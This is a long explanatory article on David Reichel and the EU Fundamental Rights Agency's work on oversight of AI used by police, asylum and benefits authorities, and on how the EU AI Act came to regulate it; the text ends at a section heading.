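# David Reichel and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights on oversight of public-sector AI in the making of the EU AI Act

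## Reichel, the Fundamental Rights Agency and the negotiation of the AI Act

David Reichel is a researcher at the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), a Vienna-based body that studies how law and official practice affect people's rights and advises the EU and its member states. He heads its work on data and digital technology and coordinated its main reports on artificial intelligence, which appeared while the EU was preparing and negotiating the AI Act, a 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others. During that time, FRA pressed for independent and well-funded oversight of AI, including the systems that police forces, asylum services and benefits offices use. FRA could only advise, because it cannot make law, enforce it or decide complaints.

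Reichel came to FRA in 2014 from the research department of the International Centre for Migration Policy Development, and has taught statistics, migration and human rights at the University of Vienna. The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum listed him in its 2025 programme as Head of the Data and Digital Sector, which does most of the agency's work on AI, data protection and online content moderation. It credited him with coordinating and co-authoring *Getting the future right* (2020), on how public bodies and companies use AI, and *Bias in algorithms* (2022), on discrimination, as well as a report on content moderation. During the negotiation he held a more junior post. The speaker pages of the Privacy Symposium, a data protection conference, list him in both 2022 and 2023 as a project manager in charge of the agency's research projects on AI and content moderation.

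### How the Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Kilian Gross, the Commission official who presented the draft in July 2021, showed four tiers in slides that appear in the Slovenian government's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The top tier covers prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which are legal only if they meet certain requirements and pass a check before they reach the market. The third, which includes chatbots, carries duties to inform people, and the fourth covers everything else and carries no new obligations.

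A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it is used in one of the eight fields listed in the draft. These fields include law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts, education, and access to public services and benefits, so much of the state's use of AI falls into this tier. The requirements in Gross's slides cover data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, and security.

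Duties then depend on whether an organisation is the system's provider or its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it in its work. A software company that sells a fraud-detection tool is a provider, and the benefits office that runs the tool on claimants is a deployer. An office that builds its own tool is both. The Commission's draft called the deployer the "user". The data-rights consultancy AWO (2023) pointed out in a legal opinion that Parliament changed the term but kept the definition.

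Two provisions that become important later were added to the Commission's draft during the negotiation. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a system. They must set out in writing how the system may affect people's rights and what they will do about those effects. Article 6(3), which Reichel calls "the filter", lets a provider treat a system in a listed field as not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions.

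Several kinds of national body help enforce the Act. Market surveillance authorities enforce its rules on AI systems, a role modelled on product safety law, under which similar authorities remove dangerous goods from sale. Equality bodies are independent public institutions that help victims of discrimination and promote equal treatment. National human rights institutions are independent state bodies, established by law or the constitution, that protect and promote human rights in general. Data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, were already supervising many of the same systems. Under Article 77, rights bodies on a member state's list can access documentation on high-risk systems.

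### What FRA may say about a draft law

FRA opened in 2007 as the successor to a smaller Vienna centre on racism and xenophobia. According to Molnár (2026), in *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights*, not everyone at the founding talks wanted a strong body, and the Council of Europe, the older human rights organisation in Strasbourg, feared duplication and competition. Molnár, an FRA legal researcher writing in a personal capacity, describes the result as a cross between an advisory committee and a research institute. He writes that one of the main limits on its impact is its dependence on requests from the EU institutions when a bill is under consideration.

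The agency uses "opinion" in two senses. The recommendations in FRA's reports carry the label "FRA opinion" and a number, and the agency writes them on its own initiative. A formal legal opinion is a separate document on whether a particular bill is compatible with fundamental rights, and an EU institution has to request it. Article 4 of FRA's founding regulation, as amended by the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/555* (2022), allows the agency's conclusions, opinions and reports to concern a Commission proposal, or an institution's position on one, only at that institution's request. The same article bars FRA from addressing the legality of EU acts or whether a member state has broken EU law. Parliament has requested legal opinions before, and FRA's *European Parliament* page gives as examples a draft directive on the European Investigation Order and a proposal on the property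 of registered partners.

The restriction's wording covers reports as well as opinions. Yet FRA commented on the AI Act proposal by name in its annual reports of 2022 and 2023, in numbered opinions addressed to the EU legislator. The agency seems to read the rule as barring standalone judgments on a bill, but not comments on one within a general report.

In April 2022, a year into the negotiation, the Council amended FRA's founding regulation. FRA could now take up police and judicial cooperation in criminal matters on its own initiative, which eucrim's *FRA's Amended Regulation into Force* called a key novelty. The preamble, however, leaves the agency's objective and tasks unchanged, and Molnár describes the amendments as a facelift, since most scholars thought the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 had already widened the remit. The change probably made little difference to FRA's work on AI, since the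 agency had already published a report on facial recognition in law enforcement in 2019.

### No formal opinion on record

There is no known record of a formal FRA opinion on the AI Act. FRA's publication calendar for 2021 lists one "FRA Opinion", on twenty years of EU equality directives. The calendar for 2022, FRA (2022), lists none, and FRA (2023) lists none between 18 October and 18 December 2023, the weeks around the final deal. The digital policy section of FRA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2024), which covers 2023, mentions a formal request from Parliament, but it concerned surveillance by intelligence services. On AI regulation, the section mentions the bias report and evidence for the Council of Europe's separate AI convention.

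Pollicino and Monti (2026), however, in one sentence of *The Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the EU's Digital Regulation*, credit the agency with "formal opinions" on digital laws and give the AI Act as one of three examples. But what they quote on the AI Act comes from the numbered opinions in FRA's reports, so the phrase is weak evidence that FRA issued a separate formal opinion on the Act, which no calendar lists.

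The Commission also invited outside comments on its White Paper of February 2020, which set out options for regulating AI, and on its 2021 proposal. The EDPS (2020), the EU's data protection supervisor, responded to the White Paper with a formal opinion in June 2020. No comparable reply from FRA is known. It is unclear whether the agency sent feedback on the 2021 proposal, but the Commission's public feedback register could show this.

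FRA's research reached the people who drafted the law. Pollicino and Monti, who worked from official documents and debate transcripts and did no interviews, found that the Commission's impact assessment for the proposal included the 2020 report in its evidence base. The impact assessment also lists the agency among several stakeholders who wanted stronger assessment of risks to fundamental rights. Parliament's research service drew on FRA's work too, but the plenary debates on the Act contain few explicit references to the agency.

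Pollicino and Monti go further, listing five points on which the Act resembles FRA's recommendations, including human oversight, limits on biometric identification and the fundamental rights impact assessment. They conclude that the agency contributed to the law indirectly but substantively. The citation in the Commission's impact assessment of its proposal is good evidence that officials there knew the report. The resemblances are weaker evidence of FRA's influence, because others also called for at least one of these measures, the fundamental rights impact assessment.

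They are also wrong that the text of the Act does not mention FRA. The Act gives the agency a permanent seat on its advisory forum. The seat appears on the timeline in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für Grundrechte und Demokratie* (Reichel, 2026), the slides of a talk that March.

### The negotiation, and where FRA appeared

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament did so in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues and reached a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament held its last debate in March 2024. The Act was approved on 21 May 2024 and published on 12 July, according to the slides of a talk in Luxembourg, *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Reichel, 2024).

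Before the AI Act was proposed, FRA asked policymakers to make sure that any future AI law would protect fundamental rights. It did so in *Now is the time to ensure artificial intelligence works for Europeans*, the press release that accompanied the 2020 report.

In the first months after the proposal, the agency's visible representative was its director, Michael O'Flaherty. FRA announced that he would join the EU's justice ministers in Slovenia on 16 July 2021 as they discussed the Act. Slovenia had just taken over the rotating presidency of the Council, and four days later it held an online conference on AI, ethics and fundamental rights. The agenda listed O'Flaherty on a panel about what AI is and why regulation matters, with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Miha Lobnik, the head of Slovenia's equality body. FRA had no speaker in a separate session on the proposal. Gross presented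 the proposal there, and Bryson took part again, along with speakers from AlgorithmWatch and ALLAI, two organisations that work on AI policy.

Reichel's first recorded appearances on the subject were at the 2022 Privacy Symposium. He took part in a panel on how the AI Act and the EU's data protection regulation should fit together, and in two other sessions on data subjects' rights and on AI in practice.

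On 20 April 2022 FRA gave evidence to the European affairs committee of the French Senate. According to FRA's *French hearing on the fundamental rights impact of using AI*, the agency told the senators that AI can affect virtually all fundamental rights, that researchers need to study it case by case, and that impact assessments are vital. It also explained what such an assessment should contain. The item gives the subject as "a draft French AI Act", which is probably a mistake for the EU proposal, since the European affairs committee held the hearing.

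FRA's *Past events* lists two more occasions that summer. The agency was due at the opening of a summer school on the regulation of robotics and AI on 4 July, and O'Flaherty was to present the annual report to Parliament's civil liberties committee on 14 July. The presentation mattered more because the committee was one of the two that led Parliament's work on the Act, and the report contained an opinion on the proposal.

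*Bias in algorithms* came out on 8 December 2022, within days of the Council's position, too late to influence that text but in time for Parliament's. FRA presented the results at 21 events during 2023, according to its activity report, which does not specify how many of them concerned the Act. That year the agency also began two research projects that continued after the negotiation, one on police use of remote biometric identification and one on high-risk AI. The second led to a report in December 2025 that builds on the 2020 and 2022 reports, according to a press release (FRA, 2025).

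The agency counted 520 written and oral contributions in 2024 that were intended to bring fundamental rights into law-making. FRA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists AI among the fields in which the agency gave timely input. The total covers every subject from border management to justice reform, so it does not measure work on the AI Act, whose text the negotiators had already agreed by then.

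Reichel gave the Luxembourg talk on 9 July 2024, three days before the Act was published. He picked out eight safeguards from the finished law: the prohibitions, the filter, risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, access to documentation for rights bodies, and the impact assessment. The preliminary agenda of a Hungarian conference on the Act, the University of Public Service's *Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI*, also lists him as a keynote speaker, after Gross. The agenda has no year, but it still gives his position as project manager.

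### Who was speaking

The statements to the French Senate and the presentations at the 21 events can be attributed only to FRA unless another source identifies who made them. FRA's news items often give the agency as the speaker, and a reader who knows that Reichel ran the AI projects may assume that he was present. In a later case, FRA's *Fundamental Rights, AI and EU law roundtable discussions* reports a presentation on the 2020 and 2022 reports and the AI Act, given to a roundtable in Sofia on 26 June 2025, without naming the speaker. The slides, Kolman's (2025) *Protection of fundamental rights in the EU legal framework for artificial intelligence*, show that the speaker was a colleague of Reichel's.

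Even slides with Reichel's name on them show what he presented on the agency's behalf, and only sometimes a view particular to him. Kolman's 2025 deck and Reichel's 2026 deck open with the same quotation about FRA as a collector of human rights data, and Kolman's list of publications matches the one Reichel showed in 2024, so staff evidently share material. The reports are even less personal, since he wrote them with others and FRA published them as its own.

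## What Reichel and the agency argued about AI in public authorities

Reichel and FRA based their case on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU treaties and binds member states whenever they apply EU law. A benefits office or police force acting under EU law must therefore respect people's rights, whatever tools it uses. Ethics codes for AI, by contrast, mostly depend on voluntary action. FRA's *Getting the Future Right* (2020) gives such codes a supporting role, since they can help prevent violations but do not fulfil a legal duty.

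The difference matters when an authority wants to limit a right. Under the Charter, a limit must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact and serve a recognised aim. It must also be proportionate and necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the aim. An office that wants to search every claimant's tax records for signs of fraud would have to explain why a narrower search would not do, whereas a commitment to "fairness" in an ethics code would not require that explanation. Reichel applied this reasoning in June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, in a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #245 Advancing Equality and Inclusion in AI* (2025). He accepted speed as a good reason to use AI, but said that efficiency alone could not justify interfering with fundamental rights.

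### Studying particular uses

This test works only for specific uses of AI, because the answer depends on what a system does, to whom, and with which data. In his July 2024 slides, Reichel complained that the breadth of the field had led to "generic and abstract discussions", and he recommended focusing on concrete uses instead.

The 2020 report followed that method. Using FRA's questions and under its supervision, the consultancy Ecorys interviewed 91 officials and company staff in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain. It also interviewed ten experts, including lawyers and staff of supervisory bodies and campaign groups. The report focuses on social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising. The first two mainly concern public authorities.

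The systems that officials described had little in common. In one country, software decides most unemployment benefit claims on its own, using data from the population register and the tax authority. Staff step in only if the data are missing or contradictory, or if the law leaves room for discretion. Elsewhere, a public body tested a statistical model on simple housing benefit claims but abandoned it, partly because the legislation changed too often. A national police force uses two questionnaires, which an officer fills in, to score the risk that a domestic abuser will reoffend. The officer can raise the score but cannot lower it, even if it seems too high. This system would still satisfy a law that required only human involvement.

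### What officials checked, and what they missed

Almost all the interviewees, in both public bodies and companies, said they used AI for efficiency. Reichel said in 2025 that users very rarely mention fairer decisions as a goal. That may be slightly too harsh, since the unemployment insurer also valued treating every routine claim the same way.

Many organisations had carried out the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law requires, but their other checks before launch were mainly technical. All the interviewees knew data protection could be an issue. Most accepted that AI could discriminate, but few believed their own system might. Officials stressed that humans reviewed the output, but rarely described what the reviewers did.

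When the report came out in December 2020, Reichel told AFP that people risked "blindly adopting new technologies" without first assessing their impact. He also warned that a system can discriminate even if its data leave out gender and ethnic origin, because a lot of other information is linked to both. In a segregated city, for example, an address can indicate ethnic origin, so a fraud model that never receives a claimant's ethnicity can still single out a minority by neighbourhood.

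Leaving out sensitive data also makes discrimination harder to detect. In his slides, Reichel quoted a Dutch official who said that without such data it is impossible to check whether a system profiles people on that basis. FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) therefore supports a clear legal basis for using sensitive data to test for bias, limited to what is strictly necessary and with safeguards on storage and access.

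The agency's main example of the harm was a Dutch scandal in which the tax authorities, using algorithms, wrongly labelled about 26,000 parents as having committed childcare benefit fraud and made them repay large sums. A disproportionate number of the parents had an immigrant background, and the Dutch data protection authority found the data processing discriminatory.

FRA also tested software that detects offensive speech, a kind of tool that at least one public agency combating hate crime already used. The researchers built three English models and gave them harmless sentences. On average, the models put the probability that "I am Muslim" was offensive at 72%, against 5% for "I am Christian", according to Reichel's slides. But the figure for "I am Muslim" ranged from 28% to 94% depending on the model, so an authority would learn little about its own tool from a test of another.

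The interviews are good evidence that gaps in checking exist, but weak evidence of how common they are. The 91 interviewees were not a random sample, and only about two thirds of the systems they described were in use. The researchers recorded what people told them and did not inspect the software. FRA inferred that thorough discrimination checks were lacking because interviewees rarely mentioned any, but a colleague or supplier may have done one without their knowledge. The agency also withheld the names of organisations so that people would speak freely, so outsiders cannot verify the accounts. Some of the most striking evidence comes from business rather than the state, such as the statement by an interviewee at an Estonian company that testing had looked at profitability and not at "the legal aspects". Still, people have little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance, so their admissions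 of uncertainty are fairly credible.

### The case for compulsory assessment

FRA concluded that the law should require these checks. In 2020 it asked the EU to consider compulsory impact assessments covering all fundamental rights, in both the public and private sectors, before anyone used an AI system. Organisations would repeat them during use where appropriate and publish the results as far as possible. By December 2022, with the Act under negotiation, FRA's position was firmer but narrower. It said the legislator "should make sure" that providers and users had to assess high-risk algorithms regularly.

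Reichel rejected the objection that such assessments are too complicated. In the 2025 talk, he described the steps, which a benefits office might apply to a fraud-detection tool. The office would write down the task, purpose, technology and training data. It would check whether the tool uses private information that the office has no right to use. It would then look for data on ethnic origin, gender and other protected characteristics, and for data that correlate with them. Finally, it would ask whether a claimant could challenge the result. In his 2024 slides, Reichel also listed accuracy across different groups and the harm that each kind of error could do. A wrongful refusal denies someone money they are owed, while a wrongful payment costs the state money and may hurt the recipient later if the office demands it back.

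He conceded in the same talk that many companies and administrations want to do the right thing but do not know how to assess bias. He proposed practical guidance alongside the legal duty. Article 27 of the Act, which was adopted the year before the talk, already imposed a version of that duty on some deployers.

### Why people must be able to contest a decision

Reichel's slides list three conditions for a decision to be contestable: people must know that AI is used, they must know where and how to complain, and someone must be able to explain the decision. This was the agency's position as well as Reichel's, since the same conditions appear in the 2020 report and Michael O'Flaherty, then FRA's director, made much the same demand in FRA's press release.

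None of these conditions is enough without the others. If a woman's housing benefit stops because a system has flagged her claim as suspicious, and nobody tells her about the system, she will probably assume that a caseworker studied her file. She can dispute the facts, but she has no reason to ask whether the software makes more mistakes about people like her. If she knows about the software but not where to complain, the knowledge does not help her. Officials may not be able to direct her either, since some of those interviewed in 2020 were unsure which bodies supervised their AI. If she reaches the right body but the benefits office cannot explain the flag, she cannot say what went wrong, and the body has little to examine.

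The lack of an explanation is especially damaging in discrimination cases. FRA pointed out that a complainant usually has to produce enough evidence to make discrimination plausible before the other side must justify itself. Someone who knows nothing about how a system works will struggle to do that. In 2020 the agency suggested a legal duty to give people seeking redress information about how the system reaches its decisions. The aim was "equality of arms", the principle that both sides in a dispute should have a fair chance to make their case. The finished Act contains articles on notice and explanation.

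Trade secrets can prevent disclosure, and some systems are too complex to explain in ordinary language. Several companies told the interviewers that they avoided complex methods for certain decisions because those methods were too hard to explain, so a duty to explain may limit which systems an authority can buy. In policing, EU law also allows authorities to withhold information that would obstruct an investigation.

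The organisations in the study had received few complaints. This is weak evidence that their systems work well, because a survey FRA cited found that only 40% of Europeans knew they could have a say when decisions about them are automated.

The Dutch SyRI case supports most of this argument. SyRI was a government system that linked personal data from many authorities to find people likely to commit fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that it interfered disproportionately with private life, and found it so opaque that citizens could neither foresee the intrusion nor protect themselves against it. However, a coalition of civil society organisations brought the case, which shows that organised groups can sometimes challenge a system that the people affected know nothing about.

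### The policing simulation

A right to contest decisions gives residents less protection from software used to choose which neighbourhoods police patrol, because no resident receives a decision to appeal against. FRA doubted that the EU's data protection rules for police would apply, since such software usually uses crime statistics rather than personal data. An official who checked only for data protection problems could therefore miss the risk.

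For the 2022 report, a group of data scientists and lawyers led by Rania Wazir simulated that risk, known as a feedback loop. Police find more crime where they patrol, the new records lead the software to predict more crime there, and it sends more patrols. The simulation has four main quantities. The reporting rate is the share of crimes that victims or witnesses report. Observability is the chance that a patrol notices a crime in the district it is patrolling. True crime is all crime, recorded or not, which nobody knows in reality but researchers can set in a simulation. The police distribution is each district's share of patrols. The researchers held the first three constant in each run and tracked how the fourth changed.

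A calculation with invented numbers, not FRA's data, shows the mechanism. Districts A and B each have 100 crimes a month, and A starts with 20% of the patrols and B with 80%. If all the patrols were in one district, they would notice 30% of its crimes, and with fewer patrols they notice proportionately fewer. Nobody reports crimes, so police record only those that patrols notice, which is 6 in A (100 × 0.2 × 0.3) and 24 in B (100 × 0.8 × 0.3). B therefore looks four times as dangerous as A, although both have the same number of crimes.

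If the force now divides its patrols in proportion to recorded crime, A gets 20% again, and the original mistake lasts forever. If the software instead exaggerates differences, for instance by squaring the numbers first, the ratio becomes 36 to 576 and A's share falls to 6%. The table adds two cases in which the public reports crimes and patrols follow the total recorded.

| Case | A's share of patrols at the start | After one month | After two months | In the long run |
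|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports, patrols follow recorded crime | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| No reports, software exaggerates differences | 20% | 6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 20 crimes reported in each district | 20% | 37% | 44% | 50% |
| A has 100 crimes and 10 reports, B has 90 crimes and 27 reports | 20% | 25% | 27% | 29% |

Equal reporting corrects the error because reports reach the police regardless of where the patrols are. But when reporting is unequal, it creates a new error. In the last row, A has more crime but ends up with less than a third of the patrols.

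FRA's results follow the same pattern. When two districts had equal crime but patrols were split 20–80 between them, allocating patrols by recorded crime left the split unchanged. A simple machine learning model called naive Bayes sent every patrol to the district that started with 80% after about 40 weeks. Even when crime and patrols both started out equal, the model eventually sent every patrol to one district. Each district got all the patrols in five of ten runs, so chance alone decided which. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

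According to the technical annex, simple statistical rules can also produce runaway feedback loops, and machine learning speeds them up. One sentence in the report suggests that the loops require machine learning, but this is true only in special cases, such as when crime is equal in both districts.

A second simulation used 25 areas and a model closer to published predictive policing methods. Within a simulated year, it exaggerated crime in the areas with the most crime even when the historical records matched true crime exactly, so cleaning up old data is not enough. Mathematical limits on extreme predictions had some success, and FRA thought a combination of measures was more promising than any single one.

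The simulation can show that a feedback loop follows from certain assumptions and which of them matter most, but not how often such loops occur in real police forces. The simulated software allocated patrols automatically, whereas real officers can question a prediction or ignore it. The researchers chose some of the numbers for convenience, for example by assuming that a police visit makes detection five times as likely. They could not test commercial products, whose makers keep the details secret, and detailed crime data are hard to obtain in EU countries. The simulated districts had no ethnic composition, so whether misplaced patrols lead to discrimination depends on who lives where. FRA's survey data make this plausible, since 22% of people who considered themselves part of an ethnic minority had been stopped by police in the previous year, against 13% of others. But FRA did not ask whether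 an algorithm had sent the officers.

The results most clearly support FRA's demand for regular testing once a system is in use. In the runs that began with equal crime and equal patrols, a check on the first day would have found no imbalance.

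## Rules for AI in policing, migration and welfare

Some of the hardest bargaining over the Act concerned the state's use of AI. Police, asylum and benefits authorities can detain people, deport them or cut off their income, and the people affected can't choose to deal with a different authority. But police also have better reasons than most companies to keep their methods secret.

### The competing positions

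The Commission's 2021 proposal treated AI much like any other regulated product and placed most duties on the provider, who knows how the system works. An office using the system would mostly have to follow the provider's instructions and obey existing data protection law. The argument for this approach was that a short list of strict rules would protect people without burdening harmless software.

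The governments in the Council, which run the police and border services, wanted more discretion and more confidentiality. A public description of how a border service screens travellers could help smugglers avoid detection. The governments also had a fair point that it would be wasteful to require the same paperwork for a tool that sorts incoming files in an asylum office as for a more dangerous one that judges whether applicants are lying.

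Parliament's amendments of June 2023 would instead have banned all live face recognition in public places, as well as emotion recognition by police and border guards. Finding one suspect this way means scanning every face that passes the camera, so limits on whom the police may look for do little to protect everyone else. Parliament also wanted deployers to assess how a system would affect people's rights, because a provider cannot foresee how each office will use its product.

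Campaign groups, including the digital rights network EDRi, wanted the bans to cover automated risk profiles of migrants and predictions of where crime will happen. They also wanted a public register with no exceptions for the police. They feared that any exception would justify installing equipment that authorities could later use for other purposes, and that secrecy would most hurt the people least able to challenge a decision.

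In keeping with its case-by-case method, FRA put more weight on examining each use of AI before it starts, and setting safeguards to match, than on bans. This depends on officials who can examine those uses, and FRA's 2020 interviews had found few who could.

The table compares the positions of the three institutions with the law they agreed.

| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
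|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public | Ban with three exceptions | Ban with wider exceptions | Complete ban | Ban with three exceptions and a shorter list of crimes |
| Filter for listed uses | None | Exempts systems whose output is "purely accessory" | Provider may opt out unless an authority objects | Provider decides, then documents and registers the decision |
| Impact assessment by deployers | None | None | Nearly all deployers of listed systems | Public bodies and some private ones |
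| Register entries for police and migration | Public, without instructions for use | None | Public | Non-public |

### Face recognition and crime prediction

Article 5 bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, which is software that compares the faces or other bodily features of passers-by with a database. Police may use it, however, to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in 16 types of serious crime, such as murder and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

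These exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law allowing them, and that law may allow less than the Act does. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. Police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, a duty that has applied since February 2025, according to FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

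The result is closer to the Commission's draft than to Parliament's ban, and it covers only live searches. Police can legally run the same search on recorded footage, though the system is classed as high-risk. They generally need approval within 48 hours, but they need none for the first identification of a suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime.

The Act also bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Software that also draws on other facts for this prediction is high-risk. Neither rule mentions predictions about places, so patrol software like that in FRA's simulation appears to fall outside both, unless it also profiles individuals. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but treats it as high-risk in policing and migration, where Parliament had wanted a ban.

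### Who decides what is high-risk

A hypothetical benefits office illustrates how the other rules work. It buys a tool that gives every housing benefit claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, based on the claimant's income, household and past claims. Claims that score above 80 go to an investigator, who can stop the payments.

The Act applies to a tool only if it counts as AI. A points list written by an official probably does not. Simple statistical models are harder to classify, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some long-established methods. FRA wants authorities to read the Act's definition of AI broadly, since simple models can discriminate too. One provider of recruitment software told the agency that the definition might push developers towards simpler tools that were just as harmful.

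If the tool is AI, the next step is to check whether the Act lists its use. The list includes systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, so it probably covers a score that can lead to stopped payments.

The supplier might then invoke the filter in Article 6(3), which exempts a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgment, or prepares for a later assessment. The supplier could argue that the score is preparatory because an investigator makes the decision.

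That argument fails because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour, so a personal fraud score counts. The filter would probably exempt a program that only checked whether a claim form had all its attachments. The duties to assess, notify and explain apply only to high-risk systems, so an exempt program would avoid them.

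FRA's 2025 report is the best available test of how people might use the filter. The researchers held 38 interviews about systems in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Twenty-six were with people at organisations that develop or use such systems, and 12 with outside experts or people who used to work on them.

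Interviewees disagreed about whether systems were high-risk, sometimes when discussing the same system. Some gave reasons that have no basis in the Act, such as that the system processed no personal data. Others pointed out that a human could override the result, but one person working on a social insurance system remarked that "perhaps one just presses the button" and accepts the suggestion.

FRA's clearest example is software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to work out where they come from. A provider might call this a preparatory task and claim an exemption from the high-risk rules. But if the software misjudges a dialect and nobody corrects the mistake, officials may conclude that the applicant is lying. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and this might apply to such a tool, although a provider could dispute whether identifying a dialect counts as profiling.

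The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the high-risk rules applied or the Commission had issued guidance on them, so some confusion was inevitable. They show that people can misread the filter in good faith, but they don't show how many providers will exploit it. FRA asked the Commission to interpret the filter narrowly, monitor its use, and delete any of the four conditions that proved harmful, as the Act allows. Parliament's legal service had raised concerns about the filter during the trilogues.

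The main check on providers is that they must document their reasoning and register the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending registration for filtered systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept registration but no longer requires it to include a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk. Authorities can still request the full assessment. The public can see which condition a provider relied on but not the reasoning, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a weak argument.

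### What an authority must assess

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out an impact assessment for most listed high-risk uses. It also requires one for certain uses in credit and insurance. FRA had called for compulsory assessments in 2020, and Parliament included the requirement in its 2023 amendments, but no known document links the amendment to the agency.

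The assessment must describe how, when and how often the office will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It must also set out the arrangements for human oversight and what the office will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

In his March 2026 slides, Reichel divided the work into five parts: describing the system, identifying the people affected, assessing and reducing the risks to each right, making a final judgment on necessity and proportionality, and providing an effective remedy. The final judgment goes beyond the list in Article 27, which does not directly require the office to consider whether it should use the system at all. A data protection assessment covers necessity, but only for the processing of personal data.

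Suppose, for example, that the benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 are fraudulent. The tool flags 500 claims, 100 of them fraudulent. That is ten times as many as the office would expect to find by checking 500 claims at random, but the other 400 flagged claimants have done nothing wrong.

If the office suspends payments as soon as the tool flags a claim, 400 honest households may struggle to pay their rent. The same errors do far less harm if the office keeps paying until an investigator finds evidence. The office should also ask whether a simpler check, such as comparing declared income with tax records, would catch most of the fraud with less intrusion. It also needs to know whether the 400 errors fall mainly on one group.

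That last check became easier in July 2026. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers, under strict conditions and only where other data are not enough. The new article allows the office to test for bias but does not require it to. FRA had supported a clear legal basis for such tests in 2022, though there is no record that its support prompted the change.

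Few organisations seem ready for this work. None of the providers and deployers that FRA interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They knew more about discrimination than the people interviewed for the 2020 report did, but they knew little about rights specific to their own field. Nobody working on benefits systems mentioned the right to social security, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

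The law enforcement finding is based on interviews with only three people from organisations that built or used the systems, so it is weak evidence about police forces in general. The finding that structured assessments were lacking is more convincing, because it held across all five fields. Even so, the 26 interviewees were not a representative sample, and Article 27 did not yet apply to any of them.

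Many relied on human review to prevent harm. In the invented office, this works if the investigator knows that four out of five flags are wrong and examines each claim from scratch, but not if they treat a score of 85 as proof. FRA argued that human review cannot be the only safeguard, especially when reviewers do not understand the system or have biases of their own.

The agency also found reasons to doubt organisations' checks on themselves. A deployer of software that assesses the risks posed by prisoners said two audits had found no bias in the software's variables, but an outside expert said the system seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. The interviews do not show who was right, but an audit of the variables could miss a pattern in the results.

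Interviewees wanted practical help, such as a checklist or template. The Commission's AI Office published a draft template on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It has questions that follow the structure of Article 27 and notes on who must complete it and when. The AI Office is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has sought deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

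The Commission says it developed the draft with input from FRA. This is direct evidence of the agency's influence on how authorities will apply the law, rather than on what the negotiators put into it.

### What the public and the claimant can find out

The benefits office must register its use of the tool in a public EU database, along with a summary of its impact assessment. Under Article 49, police, migration, asylum and border authorities instead register in a non-public section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and they do not have to include a summary of the assessment. Providers in these fields also do not have to register which filter condition they relied on, so even the authorities that can see the entry learn less from it.

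Some secrecy is reasonable, since a suspect who knew the threshold for an alert might stay just below it. But that does not justify hiding a system's existence and general purpose. The Commission's 2021 draft would have made both public and withheld the instructions for use, which seems a better balance.

A claimant cannot learn from the register whether a system was used in her own case, but Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The benefits office could do so on the claim form and again in its decision letter. Police follow separate data protection rules for law enforcement, which include an exception for investigations.

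Two deployers of software that searches for information on asylum seekers' countries of origin told FRA that applicants do not learn that the software is used. One added that applicants can therefore argue on appeal that officials overlooked relevant sources, but cannot challenge the use of AI itself.

Suppose the office stops a woman's housing benefit after the tool gives her claim a score of 85. Article 86 gives her the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The office might tell her that her claim went to an investigator because of its score, and that the investigator stopped the payments because her declared income did not match her tax records. She could then check those records and correct any mistake.

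She still might not learn how often the tool wrongly flags people like her, because the article does not clearly require the office to disclose error rates. If the investigator had cleared her without interrupting her payments, she would probably have no right to an explanation, since there would be no harmful decision to explain. EU and national law can also restrict the right, which matters most in policing.

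### When the duties begin

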